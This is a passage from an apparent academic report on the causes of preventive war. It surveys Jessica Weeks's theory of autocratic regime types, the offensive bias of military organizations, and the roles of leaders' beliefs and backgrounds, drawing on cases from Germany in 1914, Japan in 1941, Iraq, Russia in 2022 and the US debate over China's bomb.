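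The timing of a war may not be enough to show whether leaders acted from preventive or domestic motives, as in Germany in 1914. Levy reports that the historian Fritz Fischer and others argue that German leaders wanted both to fight before their position worsened and to protect the political order at home. Russia expected to complete a major rearmament program in 1917. Germany's next parliamentary election was due the same year, and the Social Democrats were already the largest party. Both motives therefore gave German leaders a reason to act before 1917.

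Private statements are more informative. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, argued for war before Russia finished rearming. In June, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a Bavarian diplomat that a war would strengthen the Social Democrats and topple many thrones. If he meant it, he risked war the following month despite the domestic consequences he expected.

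## Why some autocracies start more wars than others

Argentina under Galtieri's junta and Iraq under Saddam Hussein were both autocracies run by a few people, but Galtieri lost power within days of his defeat, while Saddam survived two disastrous wars. Selectorate theory doesn't easily explain this contrast because it predicts that leaders with small coalitions will survive defeat. To explain it, Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that many dictators answer to insiders who can remove them, and that some of these dictators are as careful about war as elected leaders.

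### Two questions about a dictatorship

Weeks sorts autocracies into four types by whether a domestic audience can punish the leader and whether the key people are civilians or military officers. She defines the audience as regime insiders, such as politburo members or senior generals.

| Type | Can insiders punish the leader? | Civilian or military? | Expected use of force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
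| Machine | Yes | Civilian audience | About as cautious as a democracy | Soviet Union under Khrushchev |
| Junta | Yes | Military audience | Somewhat more than a machine | Argentina in 1982 |
| Boss | No | Civilian leader | More than a junta | Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
| Strongman | No | Military leader | The most | Egypt under Nasser |

Most machines are party-based regimes, while bosses and strongmen both lead personalist regimes. Saddam counts as a boss because he rose through the Ba'ath Party and not the army, though he often wore a uniform.

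Weeks's first reason for expecting these differences is that defeat threatens some leaders' hold on power more than others'. The supporters in the earlier coalition of 10 stayed loyal after a defeat, but a supporter's loyalty also depends on what he would get under a successor. Politburo members who don't owe their seats to the leader can expect about the same rewards from the next one, so they lose little by removing a leader whose defeat suggests poor judgment. A minister who owes his post to the dictator would probably lose it if the dictator fell. He also can't safely sound out his colleagues about removing the dictator if the dictator controls the secret police. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis, and his foreign gambles were among their complaints.

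Weeks also expects military audiences to see force as more legitimate and useful than civilian audiences do, and to have less faith in diplomacy.

She also argues that personalist dictators tend to be ambitious and confident that force works, because they have often won power by violence. Once in power, they surround themselves with people who are afraid to disagree.

Suppose a plan for an invasion is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each of five advisers has an independent 60 percent chance of noticing if it is unsound. If they all speak freely, the chance that nobody objects to an unsound plan is

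0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01.

If fear silences each of them nine times out of ten, each objects with a probability of only 0.06, and the chance that nobody does is

0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73.

Assuming that nobody objects to a sound plan, a leader whose frank advisers raise no objection can be 99 percent sure that his plan is sound. If his advisers are frightened and say nothing, the chance that it is unsound is still about 42 percent (0.73 ÷ 1.73). A dictator who mistakes their silence for agreement will badly underestimate his risk.

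These mechanisms apply to any use of force, but they also affect how large a shift in power it takes to start a preventive war. In the report's first example, attacking was worth 150 minus the costs the leader felt. Peace was worth 110 plus 100 times the chance of winning in the second period. A leader who feels costs of c therefore attacks if that later chance is below

(40 − c) ÷ 100.

A leader who feels the full cost of war, 15, will attack only if he expects his chance of winning to fall from 0.75 to below 0.25. A leader who feels a cost of only 5 will attack if he expects that chance to fall below 0.35. A personalist dictator who escapes most of the costs should therefore go to war over smaller shifts in power.

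### What the data show

Weeks tested her predictions on militarized disputes from 1946 to 1999, using Barbara Geddes's data to classify regimes. For every pair of countries in each year, she checked whether each had started a dispute with the other. Machines were no more likely to start disputes than democracies, and perhaps slightly less likely. Juntas, bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely to start them than either machines or democracies.

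Weeks also studied how wars ended, adding the years between the world wars to her data. Machines won about as often as democracies, while bosses and strongmen were more likely to lose. Yet leaders without an audience were far more likely to stay in power after a defeat. This supports her view that they have less to fear from losing a war. It poses a problem for Debs and Goemans, who argued that the outcome of a war affects autocrats' hold on power more than democratic leaders'. They could reply that even a small risk of removal matters a great deal to a leader who expects to be killed afterward.

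*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016) discusses Weeks's book and includes a reply by Weeks. One reviewer, Alex Weisiger, finds the results for juntas the least convincing. Juntas lost three of their eight wars in the data, but Japan fought four of the eight, and Weeks counts only one of those, the Pacific War, as a defeat. If Japan also lost its war with China and its 1939 border war with the Soviet Union, juntas lost five of eight. If Japan's four wars were really one lost war, juntas lost three of five. Either way, their record looks like that of personalist regimes.

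Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, build on earlier work that also found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies, and personalist ones more prone to conflict. But Lai and Slater (2006), in *Institutions of the Offensive*, think scholars have paid too much attention to whether one person makes the decisions. In their view, military regimes start more disputes because they lack a ruling party that can control the population, which makes them more likely to seek support through conflict abroad.

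Civilian bosses provide the best test between these explanations. Lai and Slater would expect a boss with a ruling party to be fairly peaceful, while Weeks would expect him to be aggressive. Weeks finds that bosses start more disputes than machines, which favors her account, but this evidence would be weaker if many of the bosses had stripped their parties of power.

### Saddam Hussein in 1980 and 1990

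Fear of decline probably played a large part in Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. Iran had about three times Iraq's population and, under the shah, a much better-equipped army. In 1975, when Iran was stronger, Saddam had agreed to share control of the Shatt al-Arab waterway. Iran's revolution then cut off its army's supply of American spare parts, but Iran could expect to recover. Iraq therefore had a temporary advantage, and Saddam knew from 1975 what terms a stronger Iran could impose.

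Ambition also pushed Saddam toward war. Egypt's peace with Israel had isolated it from other Arab governments, and he wanted Iraq to replace it as their leader. He expected a short war, hoping that a limited offensive would make Iran accept his terms or even bring down its government. Instead, the invasion rallied Iranians behind the revolution. This misjudgment is easier to connect to his type of regime than his motives are, because the executions of 1979 had given Iraqi officials good reason not to question his forecast. But exiled Iranians also encouraged his optimism, and leaders with frank advisers have made similar mistakes.

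Fear of decline is a weaker explanation for the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, because Kuwait could never have become a military rival. Iraq was short of money because it had come out of the war with Iran deeply in debt and because oil prices fell sharply in the first half of 1990, while Kuwait pumped more than its agreed quota. Saddam called Kuwait's overproduction economic warfare. In July, Kuwait promised to respect its quota, but Iraq invaded anyway and announced the annexation of Kuwait within a week. Saddam may have doubted that Kuwait would keep its promise, but annexation went far beyond protecting Iraq's income and gave him oil fields he could not have acquired otherwise.

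Saddam planned the invasion of Kuwait with a handful of people. The army's chief of staff later said he learned of it only after it began. The people best placed to warn Saddam about a war with the United States therefore had little chance to do so. Weeks regards the invasion as a gamble that a leader with more to fear from failure would have avoided. An American-led coalition expelled Iraq's army in early 1991, and Saddam crushed the uprisings that followed.

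Hein Goemans, another of the roundtable's reviewers, objects that such a case study needs a comparison. To prove that regime type mattered, Weeks would have to show that a machine or a democracy in Iraq's position would have stayed at peace. In 1980, a more collegial Iraqi government would have seen the same temporary advantage and might also have attacked. A group of cautious party officials seems less likely to have agreed to annex Kuwait.

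### Russia in 2022

Weeks's data end before Vladimir Putin became president, so she did not shape her theory to fit his decisions. According to a political scientist interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania, Putin first won office in a reasonably fair election and then steadily concentrated power in his own hands. The circle around his predecessor, Boris Yeltsin, was too discredited to restrain him. By 2022, Russia was close to Weeks's boss type.

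Posen argues in *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) that fear of decline can explain the invasion of Ukraine. Putin believed Ukrainian membership in NATO would permanently shift the balance of power against Russia. NATO countries were already training and arming Ukraine's forces, so an attack would get harder each year. Posen quotes Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, who attributed much the same reasoning to Putin. In *‘Now or Never’*, Roberts adds that Putin expected a stronger Ukraine to try to retake Crimea and the Donbas by force, and feared it might acquire nuclear weapons.

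James Goldgeier and Brian Taylor dispute this in an exchange with Posen, *Correspondence* (Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen, 2026). They point out that Ukraine was not on a path to NATO membership, that the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had told Putin Ukraine would not join for thirty years, and that the United States had greatly reduced its forces in Europe since the Cold War. In their view, Putin wanted to control Ukraine because he did not regard Ukrainians as a separate nation. He reportedly rejected settlements that would have kept the country out of NATO. *Plan Z* (2023) compares what security and other motives would predict on four issues, and also finds the evidence hard to reconcile with a Russia that mainly seeks security.

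Posen replies that the war probably had several causes and asks only that readers take the preventive one seriously. His method can't establish much more, because he treats the theory of preventive war as valid and uses it to interpret incomplete facts. This can show that the theory fits the case, but it doesn't test the theory against alternatives.

The two explanations are also more compatible than the exchange suggests, because a leader can start a preventive war without fearing invasion. If Putin wanted to control Ukraine, its growing army and ties to the West were reducing his chance of doing so. Ambition would explain why he wanted control, and fear of decline would explain why he thought he had to act soon. But Russia's security needs would then have mattered less than Posen suggests.

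Bad information made invading Ukraine look easy. Goldgeier and Taylor write that Putin and his closest associates thought Volodymyr Zelensky was unpopular, most Ukrainians were pro-Russian and the West was divided. Three days before the invasion, in a televised meeting, Putin scolded his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, for giving a hesitant answer about recognizing the separatist regions. The meeting was staged, so it is better evidence of how Putin treated hesitation than of how he made his decision. If he had expected years of fighting, his fears and ambitions might not have been enough to make him attack.

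### Regimes that do not fit

The four types cover only about 41 percent of the autocratic country-years in Weeks's data (2,053 of 4,974), according to the figures in Weisiger's review. New or unstable regimes account for another 1,475, and other stable autocracies, including the Gulf monarchies and Iran since 1979, account for 1,446. Weisiger thinks Iran could plausibly count as a machine because its clerics can hold leaders to account. Adding such countries might change the comparison between machines and democracies.

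Alexander Downes, also writing in the roundtable, argues that Weeks overlooks regimes in which civilians govern but the military can remove them. Weeks classifies Japan as a machine in 1931 and as a junta by 1937. Her theory assumes that civilians control the army in a machine, but Japan's army and navy could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing their ministers, and in 1931 officers started a war in Manchuria against the government's wishes. Egypt in 1967 is an equally difficult case, because she treats Nasser as a strongman even though his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him.

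Weeks answers that the audience determines the regime type, so a civilian prime minister who depends on the army counts as leading a junta. She concedes that some regimes are hard to fit into four categories. Her reply makes the theory more consistent, but researchers must then judge who could remove a leader, which is often clear only after somebody has tried. The problem is probably not rare, since soldiers carried out 260 of the 501 violent or otherwise irregular removals whose method researchers could identify in a data set of leaders that Downes cites.

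Machines might also be peaceful for reasons other than the party elite. About 60 percent of the machine years in the data come from communist states, and Weisiger suggests that communist leaders who believed history was on their side had less reason to take risks. Such a belief would weaken the preventive motive in particular, as Britain's hope of catching up with Germany did in the 1930s. However, his preliminary analysis suggested that the result came mainly from noncommunist machines, such as Mexico, Kenya and Tanzania. Many of these countries may have had few powerful rivals to fear, which could also explain why they were peaceful.

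Goemans adds that a country's regime type usually stays the same for years, so it can't explain why a government attacks in one year and not another. A change in the balance of power can explain the timing of a preventive war, but Weeks did not measure such changes or sort disputes by motive. To show that personalist leaders start more preventive wars, researchers would have to compare how different regimes behaved when they faced a similar decline in power.

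### How a party-based regime becomes personalist

Recent work treats personal rule as a matter of degree. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that leaders usually concentrate power gradually, in democracies as well as autocracies, and that fixed regime labels hide this change. Under the same ruling party, the Soviet Union moved from collective leadership in the 1920s to Stalin's personal rule, then back toward collective leadership after his death.

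Conflict can also cause personal rule. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil war temporarily changes what elites want and can do, which lets a dictator take more power. If international conflicts have a similar effect, part of the link between personal rule and war exists because war makes regimes more personalist. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring a leader's power before the conflict begins.

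The personalist category seems to capture something real about autocracies. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) used six measures of personalism and found that whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes. The paper names conflict as one possible reason, along with low private investment and poor public services. This is only indirect evidence about war, but it makes the category less likely to depend on one research team's judgments.

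The most detailed criteria are those behind the measure of personalism in *How Dictatorships Work*. For each year, Geddes and her co-authors ask whether the leader

- personally controls appointments to high office;
- chooses the members of the party's executive committee;
- has reduced that committee to approving his decisions;
- has created a new party to support him;
- personally controls the security services;
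- promotes officers for loyalty to him;
- purges officers without a proper trial;
- has created armed forces outside the regular army's command.

They combine the answers into a score that can rise or fall while the same party stays in power. The question about a new party is of little use for a regime whose party has ruled for decades, so the questions about control of the executive committee, appointments and security services matter more. A researcher applying Weeks's theory would look especially for signs that the party's leaders can still refuse the ruler or replace him on a regular schedule. Reiter notes that Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine. That classification would have to change if Xi Jinping's colleagues had lost this ability.

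Purges are the hardest sign of personal rule to interpret. A leader may remove generals because nobody can stop him or because he fears that they could remove him. A purge is better evidence of personal rule if he can appoint the replacements without bargaining and they depend on him alone.

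## Whether military organizations favor offensive and preventive war

Weeks expects juntas to use force more readily than civilian party elites, partly because officers have more faith in it. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1840 that officers want war because it enlarges the army, which creates the promotions they want.

Writers often merge three claims about officers: that they prefer to attack if war comes, that they want to start a war before a rival grows stronger, and that they are quicker than civilians to use force for any purpose. An officer can hold one of these views without the others, and the evidence for them varies widely.

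### Why armies may prefer to attack

In 1984, three American political scientists published arguments that militaries are biased toward offense. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* draws on organization theory, which holds that large organizations try to reduce uncertainty. Armies face uncertainty because they rarely get realistic practice and, in war, fight another organization that is trying to destroy them. Attacking reduces that uncertainty because an attacker can choose the time and place and follow a prepared plan, while a defender has to react. Offensive operations also tend to require larger and more complex forces, which justify bigger budgets and are harder for civilians to supervise.

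In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Jack Snyder studied French, German and Russian war planning before 1914. All three armies adopted offensive strategies despite considerable evidence that defenders had the advantage. In France, offensive doctrine helped the army defend its independence. Politicians wanted to rely more on reservists, who might hold a trench, but officers argued that only soldiers with years of training could attack. Snyder also thinks officers' training affects how they see other countries. People who spend their careers preparing for war tend to regard it as likely, and if they expect a war anyway, they would rather fight it at the best moment.

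*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera 1984) shows how poor the arguments for the offensive could be. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, tried to prove that better guns help the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that men crossing open ground are much easier to hit than men in trenches.

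Not all militaries favor offense. The French army planned to fight defensively in the 1930s, even though it had the same organizational interests as before 1914, when it favored offense. Elizabeth Kier, a political scientist, attributes the change to a law that cut military service to one year, because French officers believed that such briefly trained conscripts could only defend. Posen himself found that the balance of power explained interwar doctrines somewhat better than organization theory did. When danger grew, civilians intervened. The British government, for example, made a reluctant air force spend more on fighters and less on bombers.

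### From offensive plans to preventive war

Officers who believe that attackers usually win see a rival's growth as more dangerous. In 1914, Russia was carrying out a program to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent. A German general with this belief would expect the larger army to overrun Germany, while one who understood machine guns and barbed wire would expect German defenses to hold. In the report's first example, war was worth 135, and peace was worth only 130 if the declining state's later chance of winning was 0.20. If officers put that chance at 0.50, peace is worth 160 and the state should wait.

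German officers urged war on the government in 1905, 1909, 1912 and 1914. In May 1914, Moltke proposed that the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, pursue a policy aimed at provoking a war soon. Jagow wrote that July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not avoid a conflict if one arose. By then the army's reasoning had spread to civilians, who repeated its warnings about Russian railways and troop numbers.

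In *Militarism*, Van Evera (2001) rejects Tocqueville's argument. He finds no evidence that armies benefit from war as organizations or believe they do, and he quotes a tsarist officer's complaint that war "spoils the armies". In his view, officers want civilians to buy weapons, not to use them. But to persuade civilians to buy, officers exaggerate how hostile other states are, how easy conquest would be and how dangerous it is to wait, and civilians may act on these claims. Officers may also come to believe their own claims, which Van Evera calls "blowback".

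Van Evera uses blowback, in which a military comes to believe its own propaganda, to explain away most of the cases in which officers were more hawkish than civilians, including Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. Once he sets these cases aside, he finds no general difference between the two groups. This makes his claim that officers have no innate preference for war hard to refute, because almost any army that wanted war could have talked itself into wanting it. Whether the preference is innate or acquired this way matters little to the civilians who receive the officers' advice.

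### Are officers quicker to use force?

Richard Betts compared the advice of American officers and civilians in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977). He found that officers were no keener than civilians to enter wars. They often disagreed among themselves, as in 1954, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff favored air strikes to help the French in Vietnam and the army's chief of staff opposed intervention. But once the United States was fighting, officers were keener than civilians to escalate. Betts also found that officers had the most influence when they advised against using force.

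In *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, Gelpi and Feaver (2002) examined whether the share of veterans in the US executive branch and legislature affected the country's use of force in militarized disputes from 1816 to 1992. When there were more veterans, the United States was less likely to start a dispute but used more force in the disputes it did start.

The share of veterans is highest after large wars, when voters may also be tired of fighting, so it does not vary at random. Military service also does not guarantee caution or good judgment. The Ashbrook Center's *Soldier's Voice* points out that most of the policymakers who took the United States into Vietnam were veterans of the Second World War.

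Feaver and Gelpi, in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), also compared opinions directly, using a survey from 1998 and 1999. According to the Independent Institute's review, civilians without military experience were more likely than soldiers to favor force. Respondents said how many American deaths they would accept in various missions. To stop Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, officers would accept about 6,000 on average, civilian leaders about 19,000 and the general public about 30,000. To defend Taiwan, officers and civilian leaders would both accept about 17,500. A few very large answers can distort such averages, but officers were much more reluctant than civilian leaders about the Iraqi mission, which was preventive, and not about defending a country under attack.

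*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) was the first statistical test of whether military leaders are more cautious than civilian ones. Sechser found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. This finding is compatible with the American results because Feaver and Gelpi studied officers and veterans in a system where civilians hold power. Sechser suggests that officers may be cautious because civilians can punish them for failed military ventures. Fear of losing office had the same effect on the large-coalition leader in the selectorate example.

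Officers may also be more likely to seize power in countries that already have violent disputes with their neighbors, in which case military rule would be partly a result of conflict. Weeks's results support Sechser's explanation but suggest that it also applies to civilians, since she found that unconstrained civilian dictators also start more disputes than party-based regimes.

If the American pattern holds for preventive strikes, officers should often oppose a small raid, then ask for a much larger operation once the president has decided to act. They may have good reasons, such as the need to destroy the target's air defenses and missiles first. But a larger attack is harder for the target to ignore, so the military's preferred plan can make war more likely even if officers first advised doing nothing.

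### American officers and the Soviet bomb

American officers seriously discussed preventive war from 1945 to 1950. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) traces the idea to their theory of air power. They believed that no defense could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers and bases before they could be used. Their reasoning was sounder than Foch's faith in the bayonet charge. Carter, an American air force major who studied offensive bias in air doctrine, concludes that the defender's traditional advantages of position and time do not apply in the air.

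General Orvil Anderson, who had helped evaluate the bombing of Japan, went further. He wrote that an enemy who builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force is defensive. This definition erases the distinction between preventive and defensive war, because any hostile rearmament would justify an attack.

Senior officers also raised the idea through official channels. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its definition of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could inflict serious damage. The physicist Karl Compton, a civilian, headed the board. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change but acknowledged that the decision was political. Truman, who rejected preventive war, did not adopt the proposal.

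The Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 made the question more urgent. In April 1950, General George Kenney, who headed the Air University, wrote to the air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, that the Soviet Union might have 300 atomic bombs by the middle of 1952. NSC-68, completed the same month, predicted fewer than 300 even by the middle of 1954. Kenney (1950) admitted that the probable number might be much lower but argued that planners should not "gamble" on anything less than what was possible. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1952 at about 50 bombs.

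Anderson was commandant of the Air War College, part of Kenney's university, and lectured privately on the advantages of attacking the Soviet Union. In late August 1950, during the Korean War, he repeated his views to a reporter from the *Montgomery Advertiser*. TIME's *The Five Nests* quotes him as denying that he advocated preventive war and then offering to destroy Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. He later admitted that he had chosen the number five arbitrarily.

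Vandenberg suspended Anderson and ordered an investigation. *TIME* reported that Anderson's next assignment was to command a school in Texas for aircraft mechanics and other ground crew. But he had been teaching at the college since 1947, and *TIME* observed that many officers had said the same things privately. He was punished for saying them in public. A few days before the interview, Francis Matthews, the civilian secretary of the navy, had publicly proposed that the United States be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disavowed his speech, but he stayed in office until the following year.

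The case supports the organizational argument up to a point. Preventive war appealed most to the air force, which would have carried it out. Admiral Ralph Ofstie is a more revealing example. He recommended a preventive nuclear war in a classified memo, yet told Congress in October 1949 that strategic bombing was militarily unsound and morally wrong. By then the navy was competing for money with the air force and its bombers. But Compton and Matthews, who also supported preventive war, were civilians, and the officers who favored it had no means of forcing it on the president.

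### Japan's army and navy before Pearl Harbor

Japanese officers had far more power. The army and navy could bring down a cabinet, and their chiefs of staff reported directly to the emperor. Each service wanted the enemy that best justified its budget. Van Evera recounts that the army favored confronting the Soviet Union to the north, while the navy favored advancing south at the risk of war with the United States. In 1934, Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa said that even such a war was acceptable "if it will get us a budget".

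After Japanese troops entered southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States cut off the oil exports on which Japan depended. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the navy's general staff, told the emperor that Japan's reserves would last about two years in peacetime and 18 months in a war. The navy also expected its strength to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's in 1941 to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, because the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding program. Nagano admitted he was not certain of victory, but he argued that Japan's chances would only get worse.

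Naval leaders were privately much less confident than their planning implied. In October, an influential army official let the government know that the army could accept peace if the navy openly said it could not fight the United States. The navy minister, Oikawa Koshirō, shared these doubts but would say only that he left the decision to the prime minister. The navy had demanded steel and money for decades to fight the American fleet, so admitting that it could not would have been humiliating and could have led to a loss of resources.

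Meanwhile, the army refused to withdraw from China, which the United States was demanding. Tōjō Hideki, the army minister, argued that withdrawal would waste the sacrifices of four years of war. Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro resigned in October, and Tōjō replaced him. At a conference on November 1, the finance minister asked when Japan could fight and win. Nagano answered, "Now! The time for war will not come later!"

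An officer can favor offense without favoring war, as Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku did. He had warned that Japan could not win a long war against the United States. But once he had to prepare for war, he designed the attack on Pearl Harbor and threatened to resign unless the naval staff accepted the plan.

Japan's oil shortage was real, and a civilian government would also have seen its position getting worse. But it might have tried to trade withdrawal from China for renewed oil supplies. Japan's military leaders largely ruled this out, then treated the remaining options, war or slow decline, as if circumstances alone had imposed them.

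### How plans and estimates narrow a leader's options

A leader can order only what his forces can carry out. On July 28, 1914, Russia's leaders announced a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. Their generals then told them that no plan for a partial mobilization existed and that improvising one would disrupt any later mobilization against Germany. According to Van Evera, this left the civilians to choose between full mobilization and complete retreat. On July 30, they ordered full mobilization.

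Germany had a similar problem. On August 1, the Kaiser asked to send the whole army east against Russia and leave France alone. Moltke replied that this could not be done, because the deployment of millions of men could not be improvised. After the war, General Hermann von Staab, who had worked on the army's railway plans, argued that the army could have done it, but the Kaiser had no independent experts to tell him so at the time. Van Evera doubts that the planners meant to limit their leaders' options. They saw no reason to prepare for leaving one frontier weakly defended, because they believed it would invite disaster.

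Officers also influence decisions through their estimates, even honest ones. In the report's first example, suppose that the declining state's later chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40. Peace is then worth 130, 140 or 150, an average of 140, so the state should not attack, because war is worth only 135. But if the staff plans for the worst case, as Kenney recommended, and reports only the 0.20, peace appears to be worth 130 and war looks better. Planning for the worst case can be sensible when deciding how many fighters to build, but using it to decide whether to start a war treats a possible danger as certain.

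Leaders can correct such estimates if they have other sources of information. Soviet civilian analysts got so little information from their own military that they long had to use Western figures. Even an accurate outside estimate is of little use if the people who produced it have no influence over the decision. In the summer of 1941, young Japanese officials and officers at a government research institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Tōjō heard their results and answered that wars do not always go as planned.

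Deadlines can have the same effect. In September 1941, Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if negotiations had not succeeded by early October. The navy was using up oil every day, and winter weather would make operations harder. The leaders later extended the deadline to the end of November, so the schedule was not completely rigid, but each week of diplomacy still weakened Japan's military position.

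### When officers push for prevention and when they resist

The same army can take different positions on different wars. Israeli officers were more eager than civilians to fight in 1956 and 1967, but Israeli security chiefs later resisted proposals to strike Iran. German generals wanted war in 1914, but in the late 1930s many thought Hitler was moving before the army was ready. Italy's chief of staff advised Mussolini against entering the war in 1940, and Soviet military leaders opposed the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

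Officers are most likely to favor a preventive attack when they believe they can win quickly now but not later, and when their own service would lead it. They are more likely to resist when their forces are unprepared, when they expect a long war, or when civilians want a limited operation that leaves the military responsible for the consequences. Much of this is ordinary professional judgment, but it becomes more dangerous when officers live apart from civilian society and nobody outside the military can check their claims. Van Evera regards only Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1945 as full cases of such military influence, so his theory explains few wars, though they include two exceptionally destructive ones.

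Van Evera expects a growing threat to give officers more prestige and influence, but Posen expects it to make civilians supervise them more closely, as European governments did in the 1930s. Van Evera replies that those governments were unusually alert because they remembered 1914. Civilians may also have to assert their authority before a crisis begins, because a new war plan takes months to prepare. Russia's leaders did not discover that they needed one until the day before they meant to use it.

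## Leaders' beliefs, backgrounds, ages and time horizons

Military advice restrains a leader only if he accepts it. In April 1963, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that using open force to make China give up nuclear testing was unrealistic, but President Kennedy and his advisers kept looking for ways to stop the Chinese program. In September 1964, President Johnson decided to let China test its bomb, although he had the same main advisers as Kennedy.

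Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, attributes such differences to the beliefs about nuclear weapons that leaders held before they had to decide. These beliefs concern how dangerous nuclear proliferation is in general and whether a particular country could be deterred once it had the weapons. A leader who is pessimistic about both is the most likely to consider preventive force. Whitlark compares five American presidents with several Israeli prime ministers and concludes that a leader's outlook matters more than the surrounding institutions.

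Two leaders could read the same intelligence reports and disagree about how far their country's chance of winning will fall. In the two-period example, a difference of this kind was enough to decide between war and peace. To test this explanation, researchers need evidence from before the crisis of what a leader believed, because otherwise they may infer the belief from the decision it is supposed to explain.

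### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over China's nuclear program. According to one adviser, Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted the United States to be ready to act. Later that month, Kennedy said the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb.

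In July, Kennedy first instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. At the end of the month, a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another failure like the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. The CIA nevertheless agreed to study such raids with Taiwan.

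Kennedy was assassinated in November. The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December, but it required so many flights that they proposed considering a nuclear attack instead.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned whether an attack on China's nuclear facilities was necessary. In October 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future, because China would still be far more vulnerable to attack than the United States. In a second study, in April 1964, he estimated that destroying the known facilities would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. The attackers might also miss unknown sites, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

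On September 15, 1964, Bundy and the heads of the State Department, Pentagon and CIA agreed that a Chinese test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the option of attacking China's nuclear sites if war broke out for other reasons. President Johnson approved this the same day, along with another approach to the Soviet Union, which again produced no result. China tested its bomb on October 16.

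All four advisers had held the same jobs under Kennedy, which makes it more likely that the change of president mattered. Bundy still seemed attracted to preventive action in 1964. But the two presidents faced different decisions. Kennedy probably never saw Robert Johnson's first study and died before the second was finished, while President Johnson received a summary. By September 1964, the Soviet Union had already refused to cooperate. President Johnson was also campaigning as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Each of these circumstances would have given Kennedy reason for caution too if he had lived.

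It is also unclear how far Kennedy would have gone. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents show that officials did plan, but not that Kennedy intended to attack, and Burr and Richelson think nobody can know what he would have done. Neither president attacked, so the case is better evidence for Whitlark's explanation of which leaders consider preventive force than for an explanation of which leaders use it.

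An attack on China's nuclear program might have failed because the United States misunderstood the program. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium from a reactor they thought was at Baotou. The bomb instead used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they considered far from ready and which a successful raid on Baotou would have left standing.

### Military service and rebellion

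Statistical studies of leaders cover many more cases, but researchers can't look up what thousands of leaders believed, so they use age and life experience instead. Horowitz and Stam collected biographical data on more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 for *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014). They found that the leaders most likely to start militarized disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat.

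Military service may teach future leaders to see force as useful, while combat also teaches them how badly it can go. This would qualify Gelpi and Feaver's finding that the United States started fewer disputes when more of its policymakers were veterans, because they did not separate combat veterans from other veterans. Rebels who lose rarely become heads of state, so those who come to power have usually taken a great risk and won, which may make them too confident about the next one.

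However, the conditions that bring certain leaders to power can also cause conflict. A country with hostile neighbors conscripts more of its young men, so more of its future leaders will have served. It will probably also have more disputes, whoever governs it. A civil war can bring a rebel to power and leave him with enemies across the border. Researchers can control for a country's past conflicts, but they can't measure everything that makes a country both violent and likely to have such a leader.

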